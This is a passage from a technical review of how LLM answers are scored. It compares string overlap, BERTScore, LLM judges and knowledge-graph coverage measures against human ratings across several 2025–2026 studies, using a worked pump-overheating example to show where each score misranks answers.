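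Extraction helps only if there is a short answer to extract. On summaries, it worsened ROUGE's correlation with human ratings from −0.39 to −0.75. Averaged over all 13 kinds of task, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.33. (Each kind had about 20 questions, so the figures for each kind are rough.) When the same Gemini model judged the answers, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.98 on question answering and 0.92 on average. Extraction also removes the main advantage of string overlap, its very low cost, because the evaluator has to pay for a model to read every answer and could have that model mark the answers too.

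### The narrow range of BERTScore

Average BERTScores can differ by only a few points between models of very different ability. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) gave four models open-ended questions from Greek examinations, 221 from the entrance papers of selective schools and 891 from the national university entrance papers. Google's Gemma-3-27B marked each answer against the reference, using a rubric for the subject. This study had no human raters either. The table gives average scores out of 100.

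| Model | School papers: BERTScore | School papers: judge | University papers: BERTScore | University papers: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.3 | 84.2 | 63.9 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 69.4 | 83.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| KriKri-8B | 68.3 | 69.9 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.1 | 45.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |

On the school papers, BERTScore had a range of only 4 points, compared with 39 for the judge, yet both ranked the models in the same order. A narrow range is therefore not a fault in itself. On the university papers, BERTScore had a range of 3 points and ranked Qwen last and Llama second, whereas the judge ranked Qwen first and Llama last. The two disagreed on the order of four of the six pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33.

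With a range this small, one subject can change the ranking. In Latin, Qwen's average BERTScore was 53.3 and Llama's was 62.1, although the judge gave Qwen twice as many marks. Latin supplied 149 of the 891 questions but accounted for about four fifths of Qwen's deficit against Llama on the university papers.

Some independent evidence supports the judge's ranking over BERTScore's. The university papers also contained multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which Kyriazi and colleagues marked by exact match, without a judge. Llama got 49.5% of them right, KriKri 56.7%, Qwen 66.1% and Gemma 72.5%. As in the judge's ranking, the two larger models were ahead and Llama was last. Because the questions were different, these scores can't confirm the marks for the open-ended ones, but they make Llama's second place by BERTScore hard to believe.

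A mathematics question from the school papers shows how a wrong answer can get an ordinary score. Orpheus and Hypatia have 27 candies between them. He gives her some, which doubles her number and leaves him with three more than she has. The task is to find how many each had at first. The correct answer is 21 for Orpheus and 6 for Hypatia, but Llama answered 15 and 12, the numbers after the gift. The reference includes its working, so it contains both of those numbers too.

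Llama's answer had a BERTScore of 0.71, above the model's average of 0.66 on the mathematics questions. The judge correctly gave it 0, but wrongly explained that 15 and 12 satisfy none of the conditions in the problem, although they add up to 27 and differ by three. The judge was also sometimes lenient, and gave a quarter of the marks to an answer about Ancient Greek that named the wrong word.

### Long references and the encoder's input limit

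A longer answer can score higher on similarity when the reference is long. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked for the most likely official justification. The reference was the explanatory memorandum published with each proposal. Each model answered five times per proposal, producing 450 outputs. An automated judge, with no human raters, scored each output from 1 to 5 for how close it was to the memorandum.

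Cosine similarity had almost no correlation with the judge's marks (−0.04). GPT-5-chat had the highest average similarity (0.79) and GPT-5-mini the lowest (0.74), but the judge gave both models the same average mark, 4.63. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, correlated more strongly with the judge's marks (0.42).

The poor result for cosine similarity may reflect how little of the texts the encoder processed. Lucau and Voicu used paraphrase-multilingual-MiniLM-L12-v2, which by default processes only the first 128 tokens of a text, or a few hundred characters. The memoranda had about 2,000 to 35,000 characters, and each model's outputs averaged between 2,900 and 8,600. Lucau and Voicu don't mention splitting the texts or raising the limit. If they did neither, the scores were based only on the openings of the texts, which are likely to be formulaic in official memoranda.

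The judge's marks also make a low correlation more likely, even for a good score, because they hardly vary. The judge never gave less than 3, and for one model it gave exactly 4 on coverage of the arguments in 97% of cases. The 450 outputs are weaker evidence than they seem, since they concern only 15 laws.

The judge's marks correlated more strongly with output length (0.56) than with either similarity score. The judge may have given longer texts higher marks regardless of content, as judges often do, or the longer texts may have covered more of the official reasons. The study can't separate these explanations.

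Length may also account for part of ROUGE-1's better result. F1 has a ceiling that depends on the two lengths. If a is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference, F1 can't exceed

2 × min(a, r) / (a + r)

If character counts are used to approximate word counts, an output of 3,000 characters could have a ROUGE-1 score of at most 0.46 against a memorandum of 10,000, even if every word matched. An output of 7,000 could reach 0.82. The three models with the best marks wrote the longest texts, and their average ROUGE-1 scores were 0.41 to 0.44, compared with 0.32 to 0.33 for the other three. ROUGE-1 scores and the judge's marks could therefore favour the same models even if neither measured whether the reasons were right.

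This is weak evidence against embedding similarity. It is a better argument for checking an encoder's input limit before using it on long answers.

### Summaries that are too long

The opposite effect of length appeared in German summaries. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models. They scored each summary with BERTScore and for "factual correctness", where a judge lists the claims in the summary and in the reference, then compares the two lists by F1. They had no human ratings of the summaries.

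Mistral Large 3 ranked first of the 39 models on factual correctness but 16th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, ranked second on factual correctness and 29th on BERTScore. Dalerci and colleagues traced the difference to length. Models with longer summaries relative to the references tended to have lower BERTScores (Spearman correlation −0.37), because the extra tokens had no good match in the reference. Factual correctness had almost no relation to length, because the judge reduced a wordy summary to about as many claims as a short one.

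BERTScore was not clearly wrong here. Someone who asks for a summary has reason to mark down a text three times as long as it should be, and the factual correctness score does not account for length. Which score to prefer depends on what the summaries are for. The scores conflicted only for six models whose summaries averaged more than three times the length of the reference. The other 33 models ranked consistently on both.

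Like the judge, a second embedding score, SemScore, ranked Mistral Large 3 first, and its correlation with factual correctness was 0.83. When the models answered questions instead of writing summaries, GPT-OSS 120B came first on both SemScore and factual correctness. An evaluator who chose between these models using SemScore would often have made the same choice as one who used the judge.

However, a high correlation is easier to get when models differ as widely as these 39 did. The weakest models often failed to write in German, and Smollm 1.7B did in only 39.6% of its output. The correlation of 0.83 therefore doesn't show that SemScore could rank the ten best models.

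### Long answers rated by people

The most direct evidence on long answers comes from Xian and colleagues, whose study includes human ratings of 2,079 answers from seven models. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The questions came from three datasets: ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions with several acceptable short answers; ANTIQUE, which has open-ended questions from the website Yahoo! Answers; and WikiEval, which has factual questions based on Wikipedia pages. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The model judge was GPT-4o with detailed marking criteria.

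| Questions | Rated answers | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 343 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | 1,386 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval | 350 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The same two similarity scores did slightly worse than chance on ANTIQUE and slightly better than the judge on WikiEval. Xian and colleagues attribute this to the questions. WikiEval questions have definite answers, so a good reply has to contain much the same information as the reference, whereas an ANTIQUE question may have many good answers besides the reference. About 31% of the ANTIQUE answers were to questions about reasons, the largest group, and another 26% were to requests for instructions. A good answer to either kind may have little in common with the reference.

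The same problem was more extreme in BALSAM. For creative writing, the correlation with human ratings was −0.51 for ROUGE and −0.63 for BERTScore. A good story need not resemble the reference story. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82, even though the human raters agreed with one another less about creative writing than about almost anything else.

Xian and colleagues label the −0.24 on ANTIQUE an average, but it isn't the mean of the correlations they report for the seven models, which run from −0.10 to 0.26 and average 0.02. It is probably the correlation over all the models' answers pooled. If so, BERTScore was nearly uninformative about which of one model's answers were better, and it tended to be lower for the models that people preferred. That would make it worse for choosing a model than for comparing answers from the same model, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

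Length could produce such a reversal. When Xian and colleagues sorted the answers by length into five equal groups, both ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as the answers grew longer. If the better models wrote longer answers, this would lower their similarity scores. On ANTIQUE, the judges' scores rose with length more steeply than the human ratings did, so using a judge doesn't remove the effect of length either. Xian and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of score, which may balance the errors in some data, but the errors won't necessarily cancel.

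String matching did better on ASQA when used to find specific facts than when used to compare whole texts. Each ASQA question comes with a list of short answers, and a simple check for them in the long answer had a correlation of 0.41 with the human ratings, compared with 0.11 for ROUGE-L on the same answers. The check did about as well as GPT-4o without detailed criteria (0.42) and better than Claude 3.5 (0.33) or Gemini 2.0 (0.32) as judges. Extra words don't lower this score, because only the listed facts count. But the check doesn't detect whether the rest of the answer contradicts them.

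### Where string overlap ranks models well

String overlap does best on questions whose answers are mostly names. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to write questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine that people there could answer but most outsiders could not. Some questions were about photographs. The Czech and Slovak answers averaged about 20 characters and the Ukrainian ones a little over 30, and most were short noun phrases. Two people marked each model answer as right or wrong, and they agreed closely (average kappa 0.84).

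The table compares the automatic scores with these human verdicts. Besides ROUGE-L, it includes chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words. chrF suits languages in which a word has many endings, because words that differ only in their ending still partly match. The judge model was Llama 3.3 70B.

| Score | Text questions: ranking models | Text questions: single answers | Photographs: ranking models | Photographs: single answers |
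|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Judge | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

String overlap ranked models on the text questions nearly as well as the judge did. Libovický and colleagues think this is because of the names in the answers. In the pump example, changing one word made the explanation wrong but left the rest of the text intact. When the whole answer is a name, changing a word or two replaces most of it, so a wrong answer usually has little overlap with the reference.

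Token F1 can misjudge a single answer even when the reference is a name. One question asks for the name of a singer in a picture, and the reference is "Karel Kryl". A model that answered "Karel Gott", another Czech singer, would get a token F1 of 0.5 for the shared first name. A model that answered "The singer in the picture is Karel Kryl" would also get 0.5, because the standard procedure drops "the" and leaves six tokens, of which two match. Errors like these may average out in a ranking, but BALSAM showed that they don't if one model always answers in full sentences.

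The models were also easy to rank on text questions, because people had rated only a handful of open models and the best, Llama 3.3 70B, was often 15 to 20 percentage points ahead of the others. Similarity scores agreed less with people's ratings on questions about photographs, although the reference answers were just as short. The system-level correlation of chrF fell to 0.55, and that of BERTScore fell from 0.82 to −0.27. None of the rated open models answered more than about 30% of the photograph questions correctly in any language. Evidently, short answers full of names are not enough to make every similarity score reliable.

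### When wrong texts are about something else

A similarity score detects wrong texts more easily when they differ from the reference in subject and not just in one detail. One example comes from *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested whether twelve models had memorized published medical exam questions. Each model received only the answer choices for 2,576 questions and tried to reconstruct the questions, which gave 30,912 attempts across all models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each reconstruction tested the same knowledge as the original.

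The judge's verdicts followed the textual similarity between the reconstruction and the original question. The evidence that the judge was right is also stronger than usual. The judge accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 pairs that the researchers deliberately mismatched. A medical expert who reviewed a sample of 50 verdicts, some on reconstructions and some on free-text answers, agreed with 49.

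Similarity scores and judgements were likely to agree in this task. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%, so most attempts failed. A failed attempt probably describes a different patient with a different complaint, which even an encoder that responds mainly to topic can detect. The mismatched pairs were even easier to detect.

Free-text answers to the same questions are harder to score by similarity, since a wrong diagnosis may be closely related to the right one. When Nananukul and Kejriwal had the models answer without seeing the choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. They marked these answers with the judge instead of string matching because a correct medical answer can take many forms. Textual similarity may still be useful for discarding off-topic replies, a filter that Answer A in the pump example would easily pass.

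## Scoring by coverage of a knowledge graph

Coverage scores depend only on whether particular entities or facts appear in an answer. They suit evaluators who already have a knowledge graph, such as a model of a plant's equipment or a database of artworks. They avoid some problems with wording, but an answer can name everything in the graph without explaining any of it.

### Entity coverage

Measuring entity coverage takes four steps.

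1. Choose the entities that an answer should name.
2. Find the names and terms in the answer (extraction).
3. Match each one to a node in the graph (linking).
4. Divide the number of chosen entities in the answer by the number chosen.

If E_R is the chosen set and E_G is the set of entities in the generated answer, then

entity coverage = |E_G ∩ E_R| / |E_R|

Evaluators differ on which graph entities they measure coverage against. In ExpArt-KG, Kato and colleagues use the entities that occur in the reference answer. *Knowledge-grounded Natural Language Recommendation Explanation* (Colas, Araki and colleagues, 2023) uses every entity in a product's graph and treats coverage as a sign that an explanation is objective.

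Suppose the graph has four nodes relevant to the pump question: P-101, suction valve, dry running and overheating. The linker matches node labels, including their inflected forms, so "ran dry" counts as dry running.

- C, which names the parts but explains nothing, names all four and scores 1.00.
- A, which names the wrong valve, has the other three nodes and scores 0.75.
- B, the best answer, names only P-101 and scores 0.25.

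A better linker would raise B's score, but at most to a tie with C, which already has full marks. If the linker matched "inlet" to the suction valve, B would score 0.50. If it also matched "nothing to pump" to dry running, B would score 0.75.

An answer can even beat B by repeating the question. "Pump P-101 overheated because it got too hot" names two of the four nodes and scores 0.50. An evaluator can prevent this by not counting entities that the question already names. Only the suction valve and dry running would then count, so that answer would score 0, but C would still score 1.00, A 0.50 and B 0.

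### Entity F1 and co-occurrence

Entity coverage is a form of recall, so it does not penalize an answer for naming extra entities. Entity F1 adds precision, which falls when an answer names entities that are not in the reference. Kato and colleagues count how often each entity occurs in the answer and in the reference, and use the smaller number as its clipped count. As in BLEU, an answer therefore gains nothing by repeating an entity more often than the reference does.

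precision = sum of clipped counts / entity mentions in the answer

recall = sum of clipped counts / entity mentions in the reference

F1 combines precision and recall as in token F1. An answer that lists 40 parts once each, including the right four, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 is 0.18. C names exactly the right four, so its F1 is still 1.00.

Entity co-occurrence measures whether entities that appear together in the reference also appear together in the answer. The evaluator lists every pair of entities that the reference mentions in the same sentence, or within a chosen number of sentences. The score is the share of these pairs that also occur together in the answer, multiplied by a length penalty:

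e^(−max(0, |G|/|R| − 1))

where |G| and |R| are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the reference. The penalty is 1 for an answer no longer than the reference and 0.37 for one twice as long. In ExpArt-KG it applies only to co-occurrence, not to entity coverage or entity F1.

The pump reference has four entities in one sentence, which makes six pairs. C has all six, A has three and B has none. Co-occurrence therefore doesn't fix the problem with C, because a sentence can mention two entities without relating them correctly.

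Co-occurrence scores also tend to be lower than entity coverage, because a pair counts only if the answer names both entities. In the artwork test, access to a knowledge graph raised entity coverage to 40.7 out of 100, but raised same-sentence co-occurrence only from 1.8 to 8.6. An answer that named a random 40% of the entities would name both members of only about 16% of the pairs on average, and the length penalty can lower the score further. So the low co-occurrence score alone doesn't show that the descriptions failed to connect the entities they named.

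### Triple coverage

Triple coverage counts facts instead of names:

triple coverage = chosen triples that the answer states / chosen triples

Checking whether an answer states a triple usually takes a language model, since people can word a relation in many ways. In Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues (2025), *LC-Eval*, GPT-4o extracts the relationships from the reference answer, then checks which of them a response also contains, judging by meaning rather than wording. Dividing the number of shared relationships by the total number in the response gives precision, so this method also has an F1 score.

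Suppose the evaluator chooses three triples for the pump: "suction valve, starved, P-101", "P-101, ran, dry" and "P-101, underwent, overheating". A states the second and third. B states the first two if triples are matched by meaning, but does not explicitly state that the pump overheated. C states none of them. The table is based on a graph that also has a node for the discharge valve, which lowers A's precision.

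| Answer | Entity coverage | Entity F1 | Co-occurrence | Triple coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: names parts, explains nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A: wrong valve | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B: correct explanation | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.67 |

Triple coverage ranks C last, which is a large improvement. But it gives A and B the same score, because A's false claim about the valve lowers the score as much as B's omission does.

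### Why coverage and quality diverge

C does well on entities because entity coverage measures whether an answer names them, regardless of what it says about them. "The suction valve was open, and P-101 neither ran dry nor overheated" also has an entity coverage of 1.00, although it denies everything in the reference. The same can happen with the film graph that Colas and colleagues use as an example, which links *Paths of Glory* to Stanley Kubrick (its director), World War I and France. "Stanley Kubrick fought for France in World War I" would name all three but be false.

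Entity coverage also ignores relations and their direction. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) had models turn triples into sentences. One triple gave the Uruguay national football team as Abel Hernandez's club. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5 mini wrote that "Abel Hernandez is a club for the Uruguay national football team". The sentence reverses the relation but names both entities, so its entity coverage would be perfect.

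Checking triples would catch this mistake, but a text can also mislead by how it arranges true statements. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan built deceptive stories by only rearranging true statements. Evaluators that checked facts one at a time had an AUROC below 0.65 on these stories, and so did language models that judged the whole text.

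Longer answers can name more entities. In the artwork test, the descriptions written with the knowledge graph were about a third longer than those written without it. If the number of entities per word had stayed the same, the extra length would have raised coverage from 14.8 to about 20, so most of the rise to 40.7 had another cause. Still, a model trained to raise its entity coverage could get much of the gain by listing names.

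Coverage counts every node equally, however much depends on it. In the pump example, the valve is one of four nodes, but it is the one an engineer would check. In a chest X-ray report, confusing left with right may change one node among dozens and still point a doctor to the wrong lung. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) addresses this by calculating a separate score from only the part of the graph that concerns left and right.

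Missed synonyms lower the score of a correct answer, as "inlet" does for B. Looser matching can give credit for a wrong term. Kato and colleagues also report a partial-match version of coverage, based on the longest sequence that two names share, which raises the best result from 40.7 to 47.1. Applied word by word, partial matching would give "discharge valve" half credit for "suction valve" and give "inlet" nothing, so A's coverage would rise to 0.88 and B's would stay at 0.25.

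Finally, true content that isn't in the graph adds nothing to the score. B explains that there was no flow to carry heat away, which is the most useful part of the answer, but none of the four nodes represents it. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to list every fact that a response should include. They instead measure coverage against a fixed set of texts, after filtering out facts that are irrelevant to the question. This makes the choice of facts explicit, but a relevant fact that is missing from those texts still doesn't count.

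Errors in the graph cause similar problems. Language models now build many graphs, and *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) describes how these models can invent plausible facts or produce different triples on different runs. If the prompt includes sample triples, the models tend to extract too many relations like the samples and overlook others. Even published datasets can pair a graph with a text that doesn't match it. Priyanka and colleagues cite a finding that the texts in one dataset, GenWiki, leave 58.1% of the triples unused. Those texts would therefore have a triple coverage of only about 0.42.

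### Turning graphs into text

Priyanka and colleagues provide good evidence on triple coverage because the goal of their task was complete coverage. Each model received a small graph and had to state all of it, and nothing else, in fluent English. Two models had extra training on this task (fine-tuning), and the other four saw only three examples in the prompt.

The researchers compared the outputs with human-written references using BLEU and other similarity scores. They also had two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, compare each output with its graph. For coverage, a judge answered one yes-or-no question per triple. For faithfulness, it answered three questions: whether the graph supported every stated fact, whether names and values were right, and whether relations were right and not reversed. The table gives BLEU scores and DeepSeek's verdicts on WebNLG17, the first of three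 datasets.

| Model | Method | BLEU | Triple coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | fine-tuned | 58.57 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | prompted | 55.51 | 0.991 | 0.952 |
| T5-Gemma2 | fine-tuned | 55.43 | 0.954 | 0.840 |
| Gemma-4-31B | prompted | 53.74 | 0.992 | 0.974 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | prompted | 52.86 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| GPT-5 mini | prompted | 51.94 | 0.992 | 0.956 |

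T5-large had the highest BLEU but left out about 4% of the triples, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5 mini. GLM gave higher scores overall and also ranked both fine-tuned models below all four prompted ones. Fine-tuning probably taught T5-large the typical phrasing of the references, which raises BLEU even when facts are missing.

Human labels support the judges' verdicts on omissions. One author labelled the 220 outputs that T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra produced for the same 110 graphs, and a second author reviewed the failures and the disputed verdicts. T5-large left out at least one triple in 11 outputs, and Nemotron did so in one. DeepSeek found 11 of these 12 cases and GLM found 10.

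The faithfulness scores are less reliable. Human labelers found a fault in 14 outputs from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron, a difference small enough to be due to chance. T5-large altered names or misstated relations in ten outputs, and Nemotron never did. DeepSeek caught all ten errors and GLM caught eight. All nine of Nemotron's faults were plausible details that the graph doesn't contain, and T5-large had three faults of this kind. The judges flagged only one of these twelve additions.

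Triple coverage could not have revealed the invented details either, because it only checks whether the graph's triples appear in the text. Detecting invented details requires a separate check, and these judges were poor at it even when given the whole graph.

The judges may also be somewhat worse than these numbers indicate, because the second author could see their explanations and the count left out errors that both the first author and the judges missed. The graphs were also small, with at most seven triples. DeepSeek flagged omissions in 3% of T5-large's outputs for graphs of one or two triples, but in 27% for graphs of four or more. An evaluator with a larger graph should check the judge again on texts for graphs of that size.

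### Radiology reports

Radiologists have tested a graph-based score, RadGraph F1, against their own error counts. RadGraph, introduced in 2021, extracts a graph of anatomical parts, findings and the relations between them from a radiology report. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) describes RadGraph F1 as the average of two F1 scores, one for entities and one for relations, that compare a generated report with the original.

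RadGraph F1 served as a reference for factual correctness until comparisons with radiologists showed its limits, according to *Towards a clinically accessible radiology foundation model* (2024). The usual test of a score's agreement with radiologists is ReXVal, a 2023 dataset of 200 pairs, each with a candidate report and a reference report. Six radiologists counted six types of error in each pair. *FineRadScore* (2024) compiles results on how well several scores agree with these counts.

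| Score | Kendall's tau | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RadGraph F1 | 0.528 | 0.357 to 0.687 |
| RadCliQ | 0.615 | 0.450 to 0.749 |
| GREEN, overall score | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| G-Rad | 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| GREEN, number of errors | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.83 |

If ties are ignored, a tau of 0.528 means RadGraph F1 and the radiologists ranked about 76% of report pairs in the same order. For GREEN's error count, the figure is nearly 90%.

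RadCliQ, the first replacement, uses linear regression to combine RadGraph F1 with other automatic scores to approximate the radiologists' counts. Its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of RadGraph F1, so the improvement is uncertain. *GREEN* (2024) criticizes RadCliQ for producing a single number that is hard to interpret, and instead uses a language model to find and list the errors in a report.

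The evidence for counting errors is stronger. The intervals for GREEN's error count and for G-Rad, another score based on a language model, lie entirely above that for RadGraph F1. The comparison is inexact because the figures for RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ come from a held-out part of ReXVal and the others from the whole set. The comparison also somewhat favours error counts, since the radiologists' verdicts were error counts too.

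Counting errors has a clear advantage over matching nodes, which is that some errors can count for more than others. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges list clinically significant errors separately from insignificant ones. One version of the prompt includes examples with the score

max(0, 1 − 0.15 × number of significant errors)

Two significant errors reduce the score to 0.70, and any number of insignificant ones leaves it at 1. But an unmatched node lowers RadGraph F1 by the same amount whether the error is significant or not.

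RadGraph F1 is still in use. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) calls it the current standard for clinical grounding, and *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) includes it among 14 automatic scores, along with GREEN. In the 2026 study, two radiologists also used a rubric to score the reports for 97 cases. They compared each report with the images and applied the same rubric to the original report, so an error in the original wasn't automatically treated as correct.

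### When breadth is what the reader wants

Counting facts makes more sense when the reader wants a broad survey. *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as how the guests on a podcast view privacy laws. GraphRAG extracts a graph of entities from the documents, divides the graph into groups of closely connected nodes, summarizes each group and combines the summaries into an answer. Ordinary retrieval instead answers from the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question.

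The researchers had a judge compare pairs of answers for comprehensiveness, or how much detail they gave on all aspects of the question. GraphRAG and a similar method without a graph beat ordinary retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons on podcast transcripts and 72% to 80% on news articles. Ordinary retrieval gave the more direct answers, as the researchers had expected.

To check the judge, they used a language model to split every answer into factual claims and counted them. Ordinary retrieval averaged 26.5 claims per answer on the podcasts and 25.2 on the news. The other methods averaged between 31.4 and 34.2. The answer the judge preferred had more claims in 78% of individual comparisons.

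That 78% applies only to the third of comparisons in which the judge had a clear favourite over five trials. Claim counts did not support the judge's weaker preferences. On the news articles, the judge preferred one version of GraphRAG to the method without a graph in 64% of comparisons, but their average claim counts, 33.1 and 32.9, were not significantly different.

The claim counts are reasonable evidence that GraphRAG's answers were more comprehensive. They don't show that the answers were more accurate, because nobody checked whether the claims were true, and an invented claim counts as much as a true one. They also can't show that the graph contained the right facts. As TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues point out, a model can use its own memory to fill a gap in the retrieved material and still produce a plausible answer.

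### A correctness score that includes similarity

Some evaluators combine fact matching with embedding similarity in one number. GraphRAG-Bench, a set of questions for testing systems like GraphRAG, does this in its correctness score. Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, give the weights:

correctness = 0.75 × fact F1 + 0.25 × embedding similarity

An answer with no correct facts and a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. A wrong answer can easily have a similarity that high if it is on the right topic. An answer with a fact F1 of 0.10 and a similarity of 0.60 also gets 0.225, even though it has some of the correct facts.

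The similarity term can matter when systems have close scores. On 2,062 medical questions, Saouda and colleagues found an average correctness of 0.690 for Fast-GraphRAG and 0.679 for a version of their own. A difference of 0.044 in average similarity would be enough to produce this gap even if both systems got the same facts right. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether that had happened.

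On the same questions, Microsoft's GraphRAG had the highest coverage of the reference facts, 0.649, but the lowest correctness, 0.573. Saouda and colleagues attribute this to its summaries, which lose specific details. Low precision may also have contributed, because fact F1 falls when an answer makes many claims that aren't in the reference.

Suppose the reference has five facts. One answer states four of them among 20 claims, so its recall is 0.80, its precision is 0.20 and its F1 is 0.32. Another states three of the five and nothing else, so its F1 is 0.75. The first has better coverage but a much lower F1. Which answer is better depends partly on whether the first one's 16 other claims are false, irrelevant or just missing from the reference, and F1 doesn't distinguish these cases.

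### Separate scores for breadth and depth

An ordinary coverage score can be the same for a report that touches on ten subjects and one that examines two of them closely. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) distinguish breadth from depth in long research reports. They build trees of linked Wikipedia topics and select ten branches for each research question. Each relation in those branches becomes a yes-or-no criterion, about 300 per question, and a judge decides which ones a report covers.

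Breadth gives the ten branches equal weight, so a branch with many relations can't dominate. If a report omits a relation near the root but covers others further along the branch, it still gets part of the credit. Depth gives more weight to the chains that the report follows furthest, and reduces the credit for relations that come after a gap. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

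A report with a breadth of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 gets 0.30, not the 0.50 that a simple average would give.

Three experts rated 72 reports on 12 questions, and the new score agreed with their ratings much better than ordinary coverage did, which is simply the share of criteria met. For overall quality, the average Spearman correlation within a question was 0.833 for the new score and 0.597 for ordinary coverage. Both scores used the same verdicts on the same criteria, so the improvement came entirely from how Huang and colleagues combined the verdicts. The exact figures are uncertain because each question had only six reports.

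Depth here means following a chain of related topics, not explaining why something happened. The results also depend on which model helps build the trees. Claude Opus 4.8 helped build the original trees, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of the 16 systems tested. When Huang and colleagues used Kimi K2.6 to rebuild the trees, questions and criteria for ten cases, Claude Opus 5's average fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

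### Dependencies, importance and contradictions

Another fix is to make the credit for one fact depend on others. *Mr.LHDR* (2026) tests research agents on 102 questions, each with a list of conclusions that lead to the final answer. Its plain checklist score is the share of those conclusions that a response states correctly. Its main process score bases the credit for each conclusion on whether the response also establishes the earlier conclusions that support it.

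How strict this should be depends on the facts involved. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) distinguishes weak prerequisites from strong ones. A dependent point can still earn partial credit if a weak prerequisite is missing, but earns little if a strong one is missing. In the pump example, A would lose most of its marks if the right valve were a strong prerequisite. That might be too harsh, since the pump did run dry, whichever valve was closed.

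Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, go further with GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs. Its authors describe the facts that a complete answer needs in several forms:

- single facts, and lists in which every item is required;
- flexible lists, such as "name at least two of these seven dishes";
- processes, whose steps must come in the right order;
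- relationships between entities.

Fixed rules convert these structures into simple checks, so the judge never has to assess a whole structure at once. A process, for example, becomes one check for each step and another for their order. With a list of seven dishes, naming a valid dish that isn't on the list neither raises nor lowers the answer's score.

Each check also has one of three levels of importance. The checks that a correct answer must satisfy have a total weight of 0.6, those for useful additions have 0.3, and those for background have 0.1. An answer can't make up for a missing essential fact by including more background details.

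The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, the score for one level of importance is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

A contradiction therefore lowers the score much more than an omission does. The formula gives the following scores for the three pump triples when all of them are at the same level.

- B meets two checks and misses one, for 2/3, or 0.67.
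- A meets two and contradicts one, for (2 − 2)/(2 + 2), or 0.
- C misses all three, for 0.

This is the only coverage score so far that ranks B first, but the result depends on the judge. A gives the discharge valve as the cause and doesn't mention the suction valve, so a judge could reasonably mark the first check as missing instead of contradicted. A would then score 0.67 and tie with B again.

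## Checking that an answer explains the cause

GAMUT's formula puts B clearly ahead of A only if the judge notices that A has replaced one cause with another. When the question asks "why", an evaluator can check for this directly. A good answer meets four conditions:

- It starts from the right cause.
- It states every link needed to get from that cause to the effect.
- Each link runs in the right direction.
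- It claims no cause that the evidence doesn't support.

### The causal links in the pump example

Two links explain why P-101 overheated. The closed suction valve made the pump run dry (the valve link), and running dry made it overheat (the heat link). The table gives one point for the right cause and one for each link.

| Answer | Right cause | Valve link | Heat link | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
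| B: correct explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A: wrong valve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: names parts, explains nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B lost a third of its triple coverage because it never states that the pump overheated. This check doesn't penalize that omission, because the question already states the effect and B only has to connect it to the cause, which it does with "no flow to carry heat away." C mentions the suction valve but not as a cause, so it gets no point for the cause. "The pump overheated, so it ran dry" would get no point for the heat link because it reverses cause and effect.

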